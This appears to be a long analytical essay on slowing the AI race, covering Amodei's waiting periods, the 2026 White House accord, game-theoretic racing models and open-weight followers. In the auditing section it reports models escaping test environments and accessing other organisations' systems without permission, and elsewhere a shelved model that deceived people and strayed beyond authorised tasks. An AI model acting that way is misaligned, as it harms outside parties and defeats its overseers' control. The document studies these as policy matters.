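Only the waiting period, among Amodei's proposals, has a number that can be put into the progress equation. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. But companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make their chips run more efficiently, and he sees no reason to forbid that. A waiting period for each new model would still allow that work.

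The rule works like the AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month lag but is much shorter. With the same calibration as before, and assuming every company follows the rule, takeoff lengthens as follows.

| Wait before a new model can do capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Second half of the climb (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2.9 |
| 14 days | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 days | 20.6 | 4.1 |
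| 90 days | 21.5 | 4.5 |

The 14-day wait adds a little over three weeks to the whole takeoff. The 90-day wait adds about three and a half months, nearly half of it in the second half of the takeoff, when people most need the extra time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the loss of human control, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits. The equation gives a shorter delay because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model.

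Häggström compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He had thought Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to 50, but after reading the second essay he revised the figure to 85. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

A longer wait would need a careful definition of which models it covers. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might split a large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was significant. Anthropic's rule also lets a new model do safety and security work during the 14 days, so the company could relabel capability research as safety or security work, as it could under the nine-month lag.

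### Why a delayed release may not slow development

A company can use a model for months without selling it, and nothing in the progress equation depends on whether customers can use it.

According to an October Lawfare article on the licensing of AI models, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Customers lost access for 19 days, but Anthropic still had the chips, the researchers and the knowledge from building those models that it needed to work on the next ones.

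The figures on automated research at Anthropic rose steeply between March and August. They are too coarse to show what happened during the 19 days, but the withdrawal clearly didn't reverse the trend.

Delaying a release can speed up research, because the company can use chips for research that would otherwise serve customers. If a company in Gan's baseline moved a fifth of its customers' compute to capability research, its pace would rise by about 9 percent. It would probably do this only during a short delay, since it would be giving up revenue.

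On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

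The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Withholding a model that fails its tests and later releasing a better one is what a safety process is supposed to do. Fixing the problems may have delayed other research, but a large slowdown in development seems unlikely, because the successor came out within about two months.

Anthropic's release pause also came at a convenient time, when its strongest model was already on sale. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the pause, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model first. The delay to training is better evidence of restraint, because it affects a model that doesn't exist yet.

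The pause doesn't seem to have worried investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, which came less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or to help Anthropic avoid an expensive accident.

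Release delays can still slow AI development indirectly. If they last long enough, the company earns less and can buy fewer chips. Other developers also can't learn from a model they can't use, so the companies behind the leader may progress more slowly. But outside researchers and governments can't study the model either, unless the company gives them special access. A long series of delays could leave the public thinking that AI had slowed down while companies were using much stronger models internally.

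### Who decides the pace and who gains from it

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting Amodei design the rules for his own industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are severe. Without similar legal pressure, Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If Anthropic's funders pay them as much as those employees, their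 independence will be doubtful from the start.

The November essay partly answers this. Amodei now wants the law to require the evaluators, and he wants government agencies or licensed testers to be able to block both training and release. That would supply the force that Karpf says is missing. Until such a law exists, Anthropic decides how much its evaluators can publish. For example, it redacted much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment.

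Another common criticism is that a leading company benefits if everyone slows down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Amodei had already replied to a similar charge that summer in an exchange on X, reported in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. He argued that this would hurt the leading companies' business and help their challengers, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

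Whether he is right depends on the rule. A freeze on all companies would preserve the leader's advantage, while a limit on only the most capable models would let companies further behind catch up until they reached the limit. But Amodei weakened his reply in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible only if the leading companies keep their positions relative to one another while smaller ones gain on all of them. That result might be good for safety, but it would also suit Anthropic.

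Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can slow the race while trying to lead it. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says this works best if Anthropic leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a poor trade because even Anthropic's safety practices are, in his view, far from adequate, and because Amodei concedes that the strategy also partly works from second place.

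Amodei acknowledges that his own company speeds up AI progress, which is unusual among the plans and forecasts discussed so far, but he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If Anthropic's lead has sped up its competitors by even one month, that would outweigh the three weeks gained if every company adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait.

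## The White House accord of September 2026 and the incentive to race

In September 2026, Amodei called for limits on the pace of AI that would bind every leading company. On the 29th, he and representatives of five other companies signed an agreement at the White House that commits the companies to safety checks but does not limit their pace. Economic models of racing suggest that the lack of a limit matters a great deal.

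### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a short, voluntary commitment by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Despite its name, it covers AI in general. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On the day of the accord, he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

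*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and should make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the problems they reveal get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. At the top, a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

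The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. They wrote that they were "committed to doing this", and that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the accord imposes no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

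The accord does not limit how much compute a company uses for research or how soon a new model may help build the next one. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as closer to complete and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The news that day showed how strong the pressure to hurry was. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can believe both the valuation and the warning and still decide to race.

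### Why being first can outweigh being careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains this with a simple model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance that the winning team's AI is safe equals the level of safety that team chose.

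A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who builds safe AI, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Doing so is worthwhile if

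$$s - \Delta > (1-e)\,s, \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore can't choose a level of safety above Δ/*e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses 0.2, and there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to one half, it can choose 0.4. If neither team has a lead, the winner takes no precautions as long as there is any enmity between them.

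This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a close race is the most dangerous kind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when the teams know more about their own and one another's abilities.

### What a month's delay costs a racing company

In that model, teams gain speed by giving up safety. Gan instead keeps safety research at 5 percent of compute and lets each company choose how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. Speed is still dangerous, because a faster company reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. With three companies, the payoff to company *n* is

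$$U_n = e^{-(H_1+H_2+H_3)/3}\; e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi\,p_n + B)$$

The first term is the chance that no company causes a catastrophe. *H* is cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up over a company's takeoff, and each company contributes a third of the industry's total. The second term reduces the payoff by *r*, or 0.25 percent, for each month the company takes to finish. *B* is the company's value if it survives but doesn't win commercial leadership. Π is the prize for winning, which Gan sets at three times *B*, and *p* is the company's chance of winning it.

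If one of three evenly matched companies slows down enough to finish a month later, the wait itself reduces what it expects to have by 0.25 percent. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which reduces what it expects to have by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

In return, a catastrophe becomes less likely. But the company's delay makes only its own models safer, so it removes a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three would remove. It also protects the other two companies, even though they don't delay. The company accepts the delay only if that third comes to at least 2.75 percent. A month's delay by all three would then have to remove three times as much, or about 8.3 percent.

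For any number of companies *N*, the condition is

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

*V*, the value of a month, is the cumulative hazard removed if everyone finishes a month later. κ, the contest sensitivity, measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, which is one half here. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 percent, the danger to rivals for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

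Under a common rule, all three companies finish a month later, so their chances of winning stay the same and each loses only 0.25 percent. Each also gets the full reduction in hazard. They should therefore accept any month's delay that reduces hazard by at least 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower than the one for a racing company.

Here, 8.3 percent means a reduction of 0.083 in cumulative hazard, which would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 72.8 percent. Each racing company would refuse a month's delay that reduced hazard by less than this, although all of them would be better off if they accepted it together. A month of safety research in Gan's hazard model also happens to remove 8.3 percent of later hazard, but that figure is a proportion of the remaining hazard rather than an absolute reduction.

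### How much racing shortens takeoff

Each further month of slowdown removes less danger, because less remains. Racing companies stop slowing down when another month would remove 8.3 percent, while companies under a common rule continue until it would remove only 0.25 percent. The table shows the outcome in each case.

| Scenario | Research share (percent of compute) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (percent) |
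|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Three companies, and a head start improves the odds half as much | 8 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Three companies, and speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Two companies racing | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Four or five companies racing | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

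The 69 months would suit the companies. After allowing for the delay and the risk of catastrophe, each company's expected stake is about 3.3 times as large under the common rule as in the race. The calculation leaves out everyone else who would be harmed by a catastrophe or helped by earlier AI, so a government might choose a different speed.

No government would accept a 69-month takeoff if it expected a foreign rival to catch up in one year. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent, compared with 8 percent under Gan's policy of pausing first to do safety research. The risk is higher because the safety share stays at 5 percent under the rule. A shared rule that only limits capability research would waste much of the time it gains.

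The table also suggests another way to slow the race. If a head start improved a company's odds only half as much, companies would slow down almost as much as under the one-year rule, without any limits on their research. This might happen if customers could easily switch to a better model that came out later. A government could encourage easy switching, though it would be hard to know how much this had changed the companies' incentives.

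How much of the race is due to the contest depends on which of the race's two causes is removed first. If speed no longer affected who wins, that alone would close 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies first had to account for all the danger their own research causes, they would cut research to 3.1 percent and the risk would fall to 33 percent, even with the contest still in place. Removing the contest after that would close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so either remedy would work well on its own. In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately would remove both causes.

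### How the number of competitors changes the speed

In the table, takeoff is almost ten months longer with two companies than with three, and more than three months shorter with four. Each extra company is another rival to take the prize from, and it reduces the share of the danger that each company bears from its own speed. The hurdle for a month's delay is 5 percent with two companies, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

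These figures depend on Gan's questionable assumption that the industry's total danger stays the same however many companies there are, as long as they all go at the same speed. This implies that when a fourth company joins, the other three companies' models become less dangerous. If the main danger is that a company loses control of its own models, it is more natural to assume that each new company adds to the total danger.

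Gan also tests this assumption, with quite different results. With two companies instead of three, the hurdle falls only to about 7.5 percent. Companies would then put roughly a third of their compute into research, and takeoff would last about 20 months instead of 27.7. Adding a fourth company would slow the others slightly, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry has at stake. The total danger still rises with each added company, up to the maximum of five that Gan tests. The model therefore gives stronger evidence that adding companies makes takeoff more dangerous than that it makes takeoff faster.

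Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two co-authors find that splitting up an industry does make it faster, but for a different reason. In their model, companies share a fixed pool of resources, and each divides its share between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the more of the pool goes to speed. A company can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level, but above that level companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

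The fixed pool describes an industry that is short of chips well. In Gan's model each company has its own compute, so going from three companies to two also removes a third of the industry's chips. In a real merger, somebody would keep using them. If the two remaining companies shared those chips and still put 11 percent of their compute into research, takeoff would last about 25 months instead of 27.7. Breaking up or merging AI companies is therefore an unreliable way to control the speed of takeoff.

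### When one company slows down alone

If one of the three racing companies cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the level in the common rule, its rivals also cut theirs, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

The effect on takeoff speed is even smaller. When one company gives up almost all its research, rivals with a research share of 35 percent reach top-expert-dominating AI in about 20 months instead of 18. About four fifths of the reduction in hazard comes from the company's own models no longer being dangerous, and the rest comes from its rivals' response.

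More moderate restraint has a similar result. If the company cuts its research to 5 percent, its rivals choose 44 percent and finish less than a month late. The chance of catastrophe is 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if all three make the same cut.

When one company holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They become more likely to win the prize, and a company that already expects to win a valuable prize has proportionally less to gain from going faster. But if only two companies are still close, each month of speed also shifts the odds between them more. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough and speeding up if it isn't. With three companies, the threshold is a prize worth exactly three times *B*, and Gan assumes a prize of exactly that size. The model therefore can't predict how OpenAI or Google would react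 to something as small as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

A promise by all three companies would also be fragile, because each would gain by breaking it while its rivals kept it. At the speed set by the common rule, another month's delay is worth 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent that a company acting alone requires. If the White House accord had included a voluntary speed limit, no company in this model would have had a reason to obey it.

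But the companies in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it. Real companies watch one another for years, and the fear that rivals would start racing again might stop a company from cheating. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which Gan summarises. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time, and a disaster would hurt them both. They can go on racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but permanent racing isn't an equilibrium if the risk is high. Slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their models can do.

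This gives more hope for a voluntary agreement than Gan's model does, but only if the companies agree that the risk is high and can see whether others are cheating. Neither is true yet. Companies already keep some of their best models private, and an agreement that limits what they may build would give them a strong reason to do so.

### How far to trust the figures

Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the contest sensitivity that made this their best choice, so the model doesn't predict that share. It does help explain why companies would race that fast. If a month's delay is worth 8.3 percent, impatience and indifference to rivals' safety aren't enough, because together they account for only 0.75 percent. Something else must be driving the companies to race, and a contest for the market is a reasonable candidate.

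The contest strength Gan needs is at least believable. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. But the fit determines only the product of the contest sensitivity and the prize's share of the total stake, so a small prize that depends heavily on speed would fit as well as a large one that depends less on it.

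The model also leaves out income from customers during takeoff. That income would give companies another reason not to move chips into research, so the contest would need to be even stronger to explain a 50 percent share.

The effects are much smaller if takeoff is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the hurdle for racing companies falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. The common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. It also allows more research (0.72 percent of compute), so takeoff would last about 48 months instead of 69. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap in risk, down from 65 percent.

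The explanation fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because companies would then choose more than 50 percent research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. Still, an executive who shares the typical researcher's view might race out of ordinary impatience. At a risk of 5 percent, a month's delay at the racing speed is worth 0.31 percent, barely enough to justify even a common rule.

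If a full-speed takeoff would take less than about 13 months, 50 percent research is never a company's best choice, whatever the contest sensitivity. A shorter takeoff has the same total danger spread over fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous model is worse. In an 18-month takeoff, an extra month of learning about safety removes 10.8 percent of the hazard, while the extra exposure to dangerous models adds 2.6 percent. In a nine-month takeoff, the learning removes about the same amount, but the exposure adds 6.4 percent.

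This matters because the AI Futures Project's November forecasts gave substantial weight to a takeoff of less than 14 months. But the failure doesn't mean that companies would stop racing. If Gan keeps the original contest sensitivity, companies facing a nine-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into research and finish in seven months. A common rule would stretch the same takeoff to 63 months, and would stretch a full-speed takeoff of 36 months to 84.

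The exact figures therefore deserve little confidence, but the direction of the effect is fairly robust. In every case Gan reports, companies go faster when they choose separately than when they choose together. The size of the gap depends mainly on how dangerous takeoff is, which is the part of the model that the companies and their critics disagree about most.

### What auditors can do without a speed limit

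The strongest argument for the accord is that it addresses failures that had already happened. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models left a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives will find it harder to ignore such warnings if board members receive reports directly from the safety team and an outside auditor.

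Gan's model leaves out this benefit because it doesn't represent monitoring or accidents of this kind. It does cover the case where audits persuade companies to do more safety research. If every company raises the share of compute it uses for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. This is a larger reduction than when one company gives up almost all its capability research.

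The same change shortens takeoff to about 16 months, because safer development gives a company less reason to hold back and the research share rises from 50 to 75 percent. Similarly, if each month of safety research taught people more, racing companies would speed up and lose 26 to 34 percent of the gain in safety.

The model probably exaggerates this reaction. Its companies put 25 percent of their compute into safety and 75 percent into research, which leaves none for customers. This is possible only because the model leaves out revenue. A real company would have to consider revenue, so it would probably speed up less, and audits might then reduce risk by more than Gan calculates. But the accord doesn't require any particular share for safety, so an auditor could find that all the controls work at a company that uses only 5 percent of its compute for safety.

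Auditors could also help with speed indirectly, if they made it harder for companies to hide what their models can do. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that this would make a slowdown easier to sustain, but *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that teams may take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. The results differ because companies in a single race with no agreement can use this information only to decide how much safety to give up, while companies that have agreed to slow down can also use it to catch cheating. Until companies agree to slow down, it may be safer for auditors to report capabilities confidentially to the government than to tell competitors.

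The accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. It also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, so Karpf's doubts about evaluators who depend on the companies apply here too. A law could fix both problems, but one that only copied the four layers would still let each company choose its own speed.

A speed limit would need a rule about research, such as the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety that the AI Futures Project proposed in August. The accord's auditors could check compliance if they had access to records of how each company uses its compute. The companies might also discuss limits at their regular meetings on safety standards, but even those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.

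## DeepSeek, open-weight models and rivals that follow closely

A speed limit for the companies that signed the White House accord wouldn't bind developers in China or others who build on models they can download. How long the leaders could slow down without losing their lead depends on how far behind those developers are and how much of their progress comes from the leaders.

### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

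In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It kept the training method secret. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts R1's cost at about a thirtieth of o1's. DeepSeek also published a description of how it had trained R1.

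DeepSeek's R1 showed that keeping a training method secret might protect a lead for only a few months. Once OpenAI had demonstrated that this kind of training worked, other developers knew what to look for. DeepSeek moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research.

R1 did not show that compute had stopped mattering, although investors briefly seemed to think so. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, but spending on data centres kept rising. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek was close behind OpenAI only on some tests, though it had used a fraction of the training compute.

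President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. Dario Amodei argued that R1 made export controls on chips more important. Sam Altman praised the model and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. His response is the clearest sign that a follower can speed up a leader, but a company can release models sooner without doing research any faster.

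### How far behind the followers are

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of simulations that resample the test results. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

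The difference in scores leads to a similar estimate. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Other measurements use different tests, or compare China with the United States instead of open models with closed ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. According to Digital Today, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas and found that it performed similarly to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate for hacking abilities. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight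 Models?* (2026) counts the days an open-weight model took to reach an earlier frontier score.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
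| Semafor, August 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and the frontier | 177 days |

The true lag is probably longer than the shortest of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the frontier is further ahead than the tests show.

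How far Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, trails the US frontier depends on the test. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and came close to it on several rankings. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. In May, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated K3 as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. The joint test and Epoch AI's October figure suggest that Amodei's estimate was still about right, at least at its lower end.

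Percentage gaps are harder to interpret, because the gap in scores shrinks as the best models approach full marks on a test, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall in performance at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, reported about 3 percent in October.

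A lag measured in months also describes only past progress. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. The best closed model had already reached 60 by then, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long GLM's developer would need to reach that score. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that the gap repeatedly widens when a leading company makes a discovery, then closes as others work out what it did. If the next discovery is how to automate AI research, the gap could widen well beyond its recent range.

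Confident judgments about the gap between Chinese and American models have a poor record. In early 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said China was at least two years behind, according to Fortune (2024). A year later, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones by the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was less than two years, but Chinese models had not caught up by the end of 2025.

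### How a follower advances

A *fast follower* is a developer that stays a short distance behind the leader, largely by learning from the leader's work. It can read published research, build on open-weight models, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (*distillation*), or steal algorithms and trained models. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) adds smuggled chips, employees who return from American companies, and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. The rest of the follower's progress comes from its own compute, talent and data.

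American companies also draw on Chinese work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. American companies have adopted techniques that Chinese researchers invented, too.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a follower to the progress equation:

$$\dot{F}_B = a_B\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,\max(F - F_B,\,0)$$

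*F*_B is the follower's capability, on the same index as the leader's, *F*. The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. The constant *a*_B sets the initial speed of that research. Research capacity doubles every year, and γ is its growth rate. The second term is *diffusion*, everything the follower learns from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap between them, and it stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

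Gan starts the follower six months behind, at −0.0585 on the index, just short of the Automated Coder. With δ at 0.106, diffusion initially adds about 0.0062 (0.106 × 0.0585) to the follower's capability each month, and the follower's own research adds 0.0014. The follower therefore gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader.

If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn. Diffusion alone would halve the gap every six and a half months and never fully close it. Solving the equation step by step shows that the follower closes about 60 percent of the gap in the first six months, by which time its pace has fallen by 40 percent. Closing the rest takes another six months and depends increasingly on the follower's own research.

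The 81 percent is not a measurement. The AI Futures Project had guessed that the American lead was 4–8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the constants to fit those guesses. A simpler version, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed *a*, shows how sensitive the result is:

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u), \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

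*T*\* is the catch-up time, *G*₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at that point. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lead implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

The 81 percent figure may be too high for China. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Astral Codex Ten put American compute at about ten times China's, so China would have about 10 percent as much as the leader. If a follower used that compute as well as the leader does, it would need only about 55 percent of its progress from diffusion to stay six months behind. By the same equation, it would catch a halted leader in about 8.6 months instead of 12. Chinese companies may use their compute less effectively than the leader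 does, but an American government that counted on a full year before China caught up could have less time.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even if it learned nothing from the leader. It could repeat the leader's last six months of work in less than six months because its compute would have grown in the meantime.

Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps followers. Interconnects argues that it explains at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tools. In *America First*, mtslive thinks K3 definitely borrowed something from American models but doubts that anyone can say exactly how much. Diffusion could be large under either view, since a follower can also learn which ideas work without copying any outputs.

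The distinction matters for policy because distillation is easier to limit. A company can watch for customers who collect its model's outputs on a large scale, or not release the model. Once it has a product to sell, it can't easily stop rivals from learning that an approach works. That is partly why tilmanr and Schaeffer concentrate on distillation, which they consider both important and fixable.

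### What open releases do to the race

Open-weight models could slow takeoff by making a lead less profitable. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. If a cheap substitute arrives within months, the leader can charge high prices only briefly, so it has less money for the next model. In Gan's racing model, companies slow down considerably when a head start matters less.

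Close rivals reduce the prize for arriving first, but this effect may be weakest when the models are most dangerous. When the leader completes an 18-month takeoff, a model four months behind is only at 0.41 on the capability index. Customers who want the strongest AI would then have no close substitute, so the prize could grow again.

Open releases also give more people experience with advanced AI. Outside researchers can study the internals of an open-weight model, and businesses and governments can adapt to it without relying on a single company. But more developers can join the race, and a leader that sees them close behind has less room to slow down. People who improve an open model without joining the race may also make discoveries that speed up everyone's research.

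Limits on AI are also harder to enforce once the weights are public. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models because Anthropic ran them on computers it controlled. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

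Open weights could undermine the AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month lag in a similar way. A developer not bound by the rule could do AI research with an open model only four months behind the frontier, while the leading American companies had to use older models. But racing through takeoff would still require a great many chips, which are easier for a government to find than a downloaded model.

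The strongest case for openness as a way to slow the race comes from Gan's model. If every company immediately publishes each finding about capabilities, they all work from one shared frontier. A company that does more research then advances its rivals as much as itself, so its chance of winning the prize stays the same.

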